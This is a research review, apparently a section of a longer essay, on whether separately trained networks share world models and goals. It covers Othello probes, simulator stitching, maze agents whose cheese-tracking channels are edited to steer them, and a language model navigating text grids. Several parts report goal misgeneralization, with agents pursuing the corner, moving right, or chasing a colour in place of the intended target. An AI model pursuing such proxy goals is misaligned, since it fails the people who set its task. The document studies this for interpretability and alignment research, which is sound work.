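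Networks can also differ in how well they model the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test by Vafa and colleagues of whether a network treats a board as the same state when different moves have led to it. The championship network failed, predicting a move after one opening but rejecting it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The random-game network did much better.

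Li and colleagues' own measurements fit this picture. Their non-linear probes were wrong about at least 9.4 per cent of squares in the championship network, and 5 per cent of that network's top predictions were illegal moves. This may be because expert play visits only a small part of the game, or because the championship network had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from as the other network. The two networks had the same design and learned the same game, but their maps of the board differed greatly in quality.

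Even the random-game network, the better of the two, has an imperfect model of the board. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top prediction, and found that the total rises during the game to 7.1 per cent at move 58.

### Simulators that grow alike

Othello networks are not built to simulate anything. Other networks are, and the experiments in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* tested whether these converge. Each simulator has two parts. A vision encoder, which does not change during training, turns a camera image into a list of features. A predictor then learns to compute the next image's features from recent ones and the action taken:

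ẑₜ₊₁ = ψ(z≤ₜ, a≤ₜ).

The experimenters trained the same kind of predictor on different encoders in five simulated environments, including two navigation tasks and tasks with rope and loose grains. The encoders DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are vision transformers that learned from images in different ways, while ResNet has an older, convolutional design. During training, the experimenters measured each predictor's nearest-neighbour overlap with the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 encoder, which had planned most reliably.

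The predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more like this reference in most environments, but the one built on ResNet stayed far from it. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than the encoders were. They then grew more alike but generally did not return to their own encoders' arrangement, so the similarity was not simply inherited from the encoders. With longer training, the overlap sometimes levelled off or fell.

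The paper attributes the ResNet result to the encoder's design. The simulator's competence may also play a part, because a poor simulator is less likely to resemble a good one. Planning with the ResNet simulator succeeded in only 30 per cent of trials in one navigation task, Wall, compared with 90 per cent for the reference.

The experimenters also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters. The table gives the share of planning trials in which the combined simulator succeeded.

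| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

In PointMaze, the easier navigation task, every combination worked fairly well. In Wall, the MAE predictor's early layers did not work with the later layers of the other two predictors, although the complete MAE simulator succeeded in more than half of its trials. Joining the other predictors' early layers to MAE's later layers worked much better. The test excluded ResNet because its features did not fit the interface.

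"Planning" here refers to a separate algorithm. The experimenters supply a picture of the desired outcome, and the encoder turns it into features z_g. The algorithm proposes 50 sequences of actions, has the simulator predict where each would lead, and scores each by the cost

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final features and those of the picture. It uses the best sequences to propose better ones, repeats this 30 times, carries out the first few actions of the winner, and starts again from the new camera image.

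The picture therefore specifies the goal, and the algorithm chooses the actions. Giving the same simulator a different picture changes where the system goes without changing any weights. The predictors may well have come to represent the consequences of actions in similar ways, but they had no goals of their own that could converge.

### Why capable agents must contain a model of their world

Theory also gives a reason to expect agents to have information about the world in common. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. They define a world model as an estimate of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A representation of the Othello board, by contrast, describes a state but not how it changes.

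The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the full state, that transition probabilities stay fixed, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a rule π(h, ψ) that maps the history h and a goal ψ to an action. A goal may be to reach a certain state, to reach several in order, or to complete either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

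Given these assumptions, anyone who can observe the agent's choices for every goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Suppose a door in a maze sometimes sticks. We could ask the agent to try the door ten times and either get through at most three times or get through more than three times, with a different first action for each option. A competent agent will begin with the option more likely to succeed. We can then raise the threshold to four, five and so on until the agent switches options, and use the switching point to estimate roughly how often the door opens.

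For an event with a probability of 0.5, an optimal agent on goals of depth 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent half as successful does so at depth 101. The goals must be long, though. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

The theorem supports convergence only in the information that agents hold. If two agents meet these conditions in the same environment, the models recovered from them must be close to each other because both are close to the truth. But the method uses the agents' choices, not their activations, so the two agents could encode their knowledge in entirely different ways. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. Their proof does not cover environments that the agent observes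 only in part, a case that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

The theorem does not show which goal an agent will pursue when nobody assigns one. The goal ψ is an input, like the picture in the simulator experiments, and the proof requires the agent to be good at many incompatible goals. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning starts from a world model and a goal and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and a world model and infers the goal. Their theorem starts from behaviour and a goal and recovers the world model. They note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a goal only from optimal behaviour in several environments, so identifying an agent's goal would still take much more than knowing its world model.

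### Knowing the board without wanting to win

Training did not reward the random-game Othello network for winning. The moves in its training games were picked at random, good and bad alike, so the best prediction gave every legal move the same probability. If the network learned this perfectly, it would be as likely to choose a move that gives away a corner as one that takes it. A player needs to track the state of the board whether the goal is to win or to lose.

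Tracking stable discs would not show that a network wants to win. These discs can never flip again, which makes them valuable to a player, but tracking them also helps to predict legal moves because the network never has to update their owner. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a network on random games and searched its activations for features that track stable discs. They found some, mostly in the second to fourth layers, but the results varied between random seeds, and they caution that the features may stand for simpler things, such as edges and corners.

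The championship network is a harder case, since the people whose moves it learned to predict were presumably trying to win. Li and colleagues measured how much its top prediction depended on each square. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while in the championship network many others mattered too. This suggests that the championship network had learned something about what makes a move good, or at least about what experts prefer. Testing whether it aims to win would require positions in which experts usually play a bad move. A network that only predicts experts would play that move, while one that aims to win would avoid it if it could detect the mistake.

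## Where a maze-solving agent represents its target

An agent trained to reach something has a destination that it might represent, unlike an Othello network that only predicts legal moves. Mini and colleagues looked for such a representation in one of 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The networks have the same design but were trained on different mazes, and for network n, the cheese it had to reach was always somewhere in the top-right n-by-n squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5.

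### One mouse, two destinations

Mini and colleagues studied what determines whether this network's mouse goes to the cheese or to the top-right corner. They collected about 5,200 mazes in which the two routes split at a square they call the decision square. They excluded mazes with cheese in the training region, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the rest.

The mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the cheese is closer to the corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to that square in a straight line. A regression on these three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese". Distance to the corner matters most, and without it the accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner,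 and another in which it does not go even two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

The influence of straight-line distance is odd, because the mouse has to walk around walls and the network sees the whole maze at once. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that visual closeness to the cheese triggers its pursuit. The evidence is slight, though, since leaving out this distance lowers accuracy only to 81.7 per cent.

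Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Its choices also fit a single preference, in which cheese counts for more the nearer it is to the corner.

### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network while moving the cheese around a maze. In 11 of them, the positive activations moved with the cheese. Each channel is a grid whose cells correspond to regions of the maze, so an experimenter can see roughly where the cheese is by looking at one of these 11 channels, without training a probe.

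If these channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from a different maze should change nothing as long as the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes, using a form of activation patching they call resampling. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the second maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mostly through the position of the cheese, but not entirely.

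A second measurement gave less impressive results. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on each free square in turn, resampled the channels, and averaged the change in its move probabilities. As a control, they did the same with 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
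| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes are small partly because the average covers every free square, and on most corridor squares there is only one sensible move wherever the cheese is. The control also supports the hypothesis, since moving the cheese did not increase the effect of resampling the other channels. But about 70 per cent of the effect of resampling the cheese-tracking channels remained when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's position. They suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves, which would raise both figures in the first row.

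### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then tried to change the mouse's destination by hand. They changed one number out of 32,768, setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the cheese-tracking channels, to +5.5, and let the network finish its computation as usual. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well it works, they removed the cheese, targeted every square of a maze in turn, and recorded how probable the direct route to that square became. For a route of t steps, the score is

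P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_t)^(1/t),

where pᵢ is the probability of taking the right step at square i. Taking the t-th root makes long and short routes comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels at once. These scores are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the whole route without a mistake only 1.3 per cent of the time, although it could still go astray and recover. At 0.695 the figure is 2.6 per cent.

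The edits worked best near the route to the top-right corner. One of the researchers informally estimated that they had about a 50 per cent chance of sending the mouse to the top left and about a 14 per cent chance of sending it to the bottom right. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also use information about the cheese that these 11 channels do not carry.

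Like the edits, however, activations from real cheese steered the mouse less reliably when the target was far from the corner. When Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a maze with cheese near the corner, the mouse went to where that cheese had been. When the cheese had been far from the corner, the mouse usually went to the corner. The channels encoded a position in both cases, but the rest of the network determined whether the mouse went there.

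### A percept or a goal?

Moving the peak in channel 55 has much the same effect as moving the cheese in the picture. This would happen if the channel registered where the cheese is, but also if it were part of a drive to reach it. The cheese vector, the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, allows a sharper test.

Subtracting it might seem bound to work, because removing the difference that cheese makes leaves the activations for a maze without cheese:

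h_cheese − (h_cheese − h_none) = h_none.

But this holds only for the picture that produced the vector. Mini and colleagues computed the vector with the mouse at its starting square, but subtracting it often worked like hiding the cheese even when the mouse was elsewhere in the maze. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse behave incoherently, so the effect does not come from disruption alone.

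Adding the vector had no effect on the mouse's choices. If the vector represented wanting cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often, and there was room for an increase because the mouse passed up the cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes. The result makes sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a certain place, because the network has already detected the cheese and a second signal adds nothing.

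A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first. We would expect this limit if the vector represented a percept of cheese at one spot rather than a general drive for cheese, which should work wherever the cheese is.

Neither result is decisive. In a few mazes, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese had different effects. Turner, who supervised the project, found that adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze for the network with n = 6. This is compatible with a percept account if that network's response to visible cheese was below its maximum, but then the failure of addition in the first network is weaker evidence than it seemed.

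Turner also constructed a "top-right vector", which seems a better candidate for a goal because no object marks the corner. Turner took an ordinary maze, opened a corridor leading higher up towards the top-right corner, and subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from those on the altered one. Adding this vector to the network's activations made the mouse head for the corner more strongly, even in other mazes. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority.

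However, the corridor is a visible difference between the two mazes. The vector may register an open path at the top right, much as the cheese vector registers cheese. This would also explain why subtracting the top-right vector has almost no effect, a result that puzzled Turner. The test mazes lack the corridor, so there is nothing to remove, and the vector works only when added. The cheese vector works only when subtracted because those mazes already contain cheese. If the top-right vector instead set the priority of the corner, both adding and subtracting it should work, since the mouse is already drawn there.

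Transfers between mazes of different sizes also suggest that the top-right vector carries a position in the picture rather than the idea of a corner. A top-right vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes have padding around them, so their top-right corner can be at the same place in the picture as a central spot in a large maze.

So neither vector clearly isolates what makes the mouse prefer the corner. The preference exists even without cheese or an added corridor. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) gave a network from the same family a maze without cheese, and it moved up, towards the corner, with a probability of more than 80 per cent. In a maze where the path to the corner began with a step to the left, it went left with a probability of 96 per cent, so it had not simply learned to go up.

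*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) looks for the source of the preference in the last convolutional layer of the network with n = 5. When channel 121 in that layer is highly active, the mouse goes up. In mazes like those from training, high activity almost always means the way to the cheese is up. When the cheese is outside the training region, the mouse still goes up about 95 per cent of the time when the channel is highly active, but this usually leads it to the corner rather than the cheese. A similar channel does the same for moves to the right.

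To test whether channel 121 causes these mistakes, the experimenter switched it off in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. This suggests that the network represents the cheese in its middle layers, and that whether the mouse heads for the cheese or the corner is determined somewhere between there and the final layers. Channel 121 is not the only cause, since the mouse still missed the cheese in nearly half the mazes without it.

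Mini and colleagues describe their 11 channels as goal representations and as part of an internal "motivational API", by analogy with the interface that one program uses to control another. Their first write-up also gives a more modest account, in which the channels pass the position of the cheese to circuits that pursue it. A reader asked why they regarded channel 55 as part of a motivation instead of a belief about where the cheese is. They replied that a motivation must be made of simpler parts that are not motivations, and that a signal that determines which location attracts the mouse is one of these parts. They added that the channels are not interchangeable copies of one belief. For example, editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel may feed a slightly different tendency to pursue cheese.

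This reply is reasonable about the whole circuit, but it doesn't show that the channels are a goal. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would also need to track it, and could use the same 11 channels. In the terms used earlier, the channels are a target representation. To find the goal, one would have to change what the mouse seeks without changing its information about where everything is.

### What the other maze networks share

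Comparisons across the 15 networks mostly concern behaviour. Mini and colleagues repeated their regression on the 13 networks with n from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the first two networks because they did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region.

| Distance | Networks in which a greater distance makes cheese less likely | No effect | Opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
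| Cheese to corner | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The networks share two of the three tendencies. Even the network with n = 15, which had found cheese across a large part of the maze, was less likely to go for cheese far from the corner. But agreement in the direction of an effect is a loose standard, since two networks can both prefer nearby cheese and still choose differently in many mazes. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients, because the distances are correlated. The networks were also trained on different mazes, so the comparison does not show how much goals vary with the random seed alone.

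Turner also recomputed the cheese vector for each of the other networks. Before seeing the results, Turner had estimated an 80 per cent chance that the vector would visibly work in at least seven of the 14. It worked in nearly all. The exceptions were the network with n = 1, whose mouse never goes out of its way for cheese, and perhaps the one with n = 2, whose mouse rarely does. Turner judged this from example mazes rather than by measuring an average effect.

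This is evidence that most of the networks have information about the cheese at the same depth and use it. It doesn't show that they encode that information in the same way, because Turner derived a separate vector from each network's activations. None of these studies reports searching a second network for cheese-tracking channels, comparing how two networks arrange the same mazes, or trying one network's cheese vector in another. Since the networks have the same design, an experimenter could also stitch them together at the layer with the 11 channels and see whether the mouse still finds the cheese.

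Similar channels in other convolutional networks would be less surprising than similar directions in two transformers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so if a filter responds to cheese, its output moves when the cheese moves. Training only has to produce the filter, because the network's design already determines how the channel represents the cheese's position.

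Trim and Grayston inspected the first layer of their network and a layer in the next block, and found channels that responded to the mouse but none that singled out the cheese. They suggest that the network may not have needed to detect the cheese because it was always in a similar place, or that it may detect the cheese only in deeper layers, which would be consistent with Mini and colleagues' results.

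A clearer case comes from CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to get an agent to ask for help when it was about to pursue the wrong goal. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that it did not represent the coin at all. So one agent may have no representation of a target that another tracks closely, which is a more basic difference than having different goals.

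### A language model on a text grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that navigated grids written as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with one token for each square, and the model reasoned in writing before choosing each move. Its prompt included the instruction to take the shortest route to the square marked G, whereas the maze networks had acquired their destinations in training.

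Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to find out what the model represents about the grid. Given the activations and the coordinates of one square, the probe classified that square as wall, open space, agent or goal. A non-linear probe labelled 75.7 per cent of the squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear one. For each grid, the researchers then picked the square to which the probe gave the highest probability of being the goal. This was often the wrong square on large grids, but it was on average less than two steps from the right one.

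Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The comparison does not establish this, because of how they built the linear probe. Its score for labelling the square (x, y) as the goal has the form

w·h + ax + by + c,

where h is the list of activations and w, a, b and c are fitted numbers. For any given grid, w·h is a constant, so the score can only rise or fall steadily across the squares. It cannot peak at a square in the middle. The linear probe would therefore fail to find most goals even if the model encoded their row and column along two simple directions. To locate a goal, a probe has to combine h with x and y by something like multiplication, as the non-linear probe can. This is the same kind of mistake as probing Othello networks for black and white discs. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's row and column from h alone.

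Another of their results suggests that such a test might succeed. Linear probes predicted the number of steps to the goal from the activations nearly as well as non-linear probes did. Before the model reasoned, the average error was 3.4 steps for linear probes and 3.2 for non-linear ones.

The decoded maps may also be blurry partly because of the probe. A grid has only one goal square, so Arghal and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer labels until all labels were equally common. A probe trained this way will apply the label "goal" to too many squares. When they trained separate probes for each grid size, the label became more precise, but on larger grids the probes missed the true goal more often.

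The information about the grid fades as the model reasons. The non-linear probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75 per cent before the written reasoning to 60 per cent after it, and the probe identified the goal square less often. The model may no longer need a map of the grid at the end of the prompt once it has worked out its next move.

Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the model acts on the map that the probe decodes. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal for the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many failures come from a faulty map rather than from the lack of a goal. This is possible, but the real grid generally predicted the moves better than the decoded map did. On 7-by-7 grids, for instance, 97.3 per cent of moves were optimal for the real grid and 90.1 per cent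 for the decoded one. If the decoded map guided the model, one would expect the reverse. The decoded map did better when the researchers considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

Patching tests what the model uses more directly than probing does. In the patching experiments mentioned earlier, Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct move. They copied activations from one run to the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, either at the grid's tokens or where the probes had read. None of these 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move. Patching all layers at once succeeded, but this is weak evidence of where the model represents the goal. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other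 grid, and replacing them at the token just before the answer is close to copying the other answer.

### Decoding the next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues then looked for a plan by training a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at three tokens. This decoder had to output all ten moves at once, so that it could not build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. They counted a prediction of the first N moves as correct only if all N were right.

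The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time from activations after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For five moves or more, predictions from the earlier activations were more accurate, though only 7.3 per cent were correct for five moves, 5.0 per cent for six and 3.8 per cent for seven. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift during reasoning from representing a longer route to representing the next step.

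Random guessing among four directions is a weak baseline for the longer predictions, since it gets five moves in a row right only 0.1 per cent of the time. On a grid without walls, a shortest route never needs more than two directions. A decoder given only that the goal is above and to the right could choose between two moves each time and get all five right about 3 per cent of the time. The score of 7.3 per cent is higher, but much of it could come from approximate information about where the goal is.

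Arghal and colleagues varied the decoder's size to check that it was not solving the grids itself. A four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one, which is some evidence that the information was already in the activations. But this does not show that the model used the information as a plan. The model chose each later move after seeing the updated grid, so the decoder may have predicted future decisions from the map and the target rather than read out decisions already made. No experiment changed the decoded route to see whether the present move changed with it, so the route does not yet count as a plan representation under the definition used earlier.

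### Comparing the two navigators

The maze network and the language model both represent roughly where the sought object is, though the evidence in each case comes from a single network.

Nobody has compared the geometry of the two systems' representations. Researchers could give both systems the same mazes, as pictures to one and text to the other, and count shared neighbours, as others have done for photographs and captions. A high score might reflect only the walls, because two mazes with the same walls could be neighbours in both systems wherever the target is. To test whether the systems represent the target similarly, researchers would have to keep the walls fixed and move only the target.

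Altering one activation in the maze network can redirect the mouse, while replacing activations at a single layer never changed the language model's move. This difference could come from how information travels through the two designs rather than from how they represent a target. In the maze network, everything that later layers receive about the picture passes through the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. In a language model, later tokens can draw on the text of the grid at many layers, so changing one layer may leave other routes open.

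The two systems also share a weakness that concerns goals more than targets. Because of something in its training, each can be drawn away from the target, as the maze agent was by the corner. Arghal and colleagues saw this when they put a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest the model had learned from other text that keys bring progress in games. A probe that located G perfectly would not have predicted that the key would attract the model.

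Networks with the same design can represent the same kind of space differently if they are trained for different purposes. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on grids. A model trained to predict random walks developed a map-like representation. Models trained to produce shortest routes to a goal instead relied on move directions in every layer. One of these still did so after further training on random walks, although it generalised better than before. If target representations depend on training in the same way, a method that can read them in a model trained by exploration could fail on one trained to reach goals.

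## Whether agents trained alike pursue the same goals

To find out whether separately trained agents pursue the same goals, and don't just represent things alike, researchers train several agents in the same way, then test them in situations where different goals that fit the training would lead to different actions.

### The coin or the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, and only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agents still went to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin.

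The researchers also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Even a 2 per cent share made agents miss the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced misses further. For comparison, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level still collected it somewhat more often than this accidental rate, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

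A further test examined whether the agents had learned to reach the end wall or to move right, instead of to get the coin. Like many agents trained by reinforcement learning, they have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials. So the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

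The actor and the critic share convolutional layers and learned from the same levels. If they can learn different substitutes for the coin, two separate agents could certainly do so too, even if they represented the level in the same way.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second test, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. Agents trained from several random seeds behaved similarly, which suggests they had converged on colour rather than shape.

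However, agreement between a few seeds is weak evidence. Even if a fifth of all agents trained this way preferred the line, all five agents in a sample would still prefer the gem about a third of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found another problem when they tried to reproduce the result. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. In a sample of large mazes, this made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so in many trials the gem may have been the only object the agent could see.

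### A thousand agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version, with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that survived the shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents, in groups of 100 or 512 that differed only in their random seed.

Each agent faced 1,000 new mazes for every pair of objects. The researchers measured competence by how many steps the agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a typical trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent can step on one object on its way to the other. This happened about 20 per cent of the time when the researchers made one of the objects invisible, so they counted 80 per cent, not 100, as a full preference.

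The first 100 agents were trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, although several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line and others the gem, and most remained competent. The consistent preference in the original maze could likewise have hidden a division that a different test would show.

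Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation is that the agents detect the line in different ways. An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both. On a black background, the test objects appear as follows:

| Test pair | In the red grid | In the green grid |
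|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | both | only the gem |
| Green line, yellow gem | only the gem | both |
| Red line, green line | only the red line | only the green line |

An agent that relies on the green grid should therefore choose the green line over the red one, and the yellow gem over the red line. To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. These split about evenly between the red and green lines, and many showed no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

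The choice of colour channel can't explain all the differences between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it cared about shape as well as colour. The behaviour of another group of 100 agents is harder to explain. They trained on a red line against a black background. The line is visible only in the red grid, so they had no choice of colour channel. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, which differ only in shape in the red grid, the agents split about evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not explain this result.

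The largest group had 512 agents, all trained on a white line, which appears in all three grids. The researchers tested them on 11 pairs of objects and found several unique agents. Only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when the lines appeared in only one grid. If a preference occurs in one agent out of 500, an experimenter would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

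### Training that fits several goals

These agents' training was underspecified, because several different goals would have earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the general case, in which two sets of weights can perform equally well on the training data but differently elsewhere. Which set a network ends up with depends on chance and on its inductive biases, the tendencies of its design and training method to favour some solutions over others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of underspecification "goal-environment ambiguity".

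Separately trained agents will converge on one of the goals if a bias strongly favours it, even if it is not the goal the designers intended. If the biases are weak, the goal each agent learns depends on chance, so the agents diverge. "Move right" in CoinRun looks like a case of strong bias, and the choice between red and green looks more like chance.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a wrong goal can survive training even if some training situations expose it, as long as they are rare. Suppose the return, or total reward per maze, lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any agent within ε of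 the best average return, and α ≤ ε, it can end with an agent that ignores the cheese.

The theorem proves only that this can happen. In CoinRun, 2 per cent of levels were enough to change what most agents did.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that always went to the corner would then keep getting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will be within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods produced agents with the wrong goal less often than training on randomly drawn levels did, but still did so sometimes.

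Such training should make agents more alike in their pursuit of the cheese, but it can only remove differences that show up in at least one available level. If the target in every maze is a yellow line, no choice of mazes will reveal whether an agent is looking for red or green.

Brown and Young provide evidence that biases and training history shape goals in regular ways. They trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object, so that the difference between two objects' scores gave the probability that the agent would choose one over the other. Although training had not required such consistency, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of pairs left out of the fitting.

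The preferences of Brown and Young's agents generally depended more on shape than on colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. The agents also still favoured features of the first object after training on the second, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training sequence alone, so chance did not decide everything. But they trained only one agent for each of these sequences, so the results do not show how much agents with the same history would differ.

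### A different goal or a different way of seeing

It is unclear whether an agent that looks for red and one that looks for green have different goals. Both may seek the yellow line but recognise it by different signs, or one may seek red things and the other green things. Their behaviour in the training mazes fits both descriptions.

Some of the differences are clearly perceptual. A white line and a yellow line differ only in the blue grid, so an agent that ignores blue cannot prefer one to the other. Two of the 512 white-line agents behaved this way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list them as outliers, which suggests most of the others could tell the two lines apart.

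An agent that ranks a green line above a red line, and a red line above a yellow gem, must respond to more than one colour and probably to shape. Its choices therefore look more like preferences among things it can distinguish, but its ranking might still reflect how strongly each object activates a single detector for "the thing to reach".

*Goal Misgeneralization* avoids this problem by defining goals through behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal. By this standard, the red-seeking and green-seeking agents have different goals no matter where in the network the difference arises. But the location matters to someone who wants to read goals from activations, because if the difference is in an early detector, they would be wrong to look for it in the layers that choose between targets.

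### Joining one agent's perception to another's control

Researchers can use stitching to find which part of an agent a difference comes from. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) took agents that drive a simulated car and split each one into an encoder and a controller. The encoder consists of the convolutional layers that process the image, and the controller consists of the layers that turn the encoder's output into steering and acceleration. They then joined encoders and controllers from different training runs.

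An intact agent scored 829 on a track with green grass. Joining the encoder of one such agent directly to the controller of another, trained with a different seed, gave a score of only 175.

R3L solves this by describing each picture through its similarity to a fixed set of reference pictures, called anchors. If x is the encoder's output for the picture and a₁, …, a_d are its outputs for the anchors, the controller receives

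z = [cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_d)].

Two encoders that agree on which pictures are alike should therefore produce similar lists. Both agents need matching anchors, which the researchers obtained by recolouring pictures or repeating the same actions on both tracks. The agents also need to be trained on these lists from the start.

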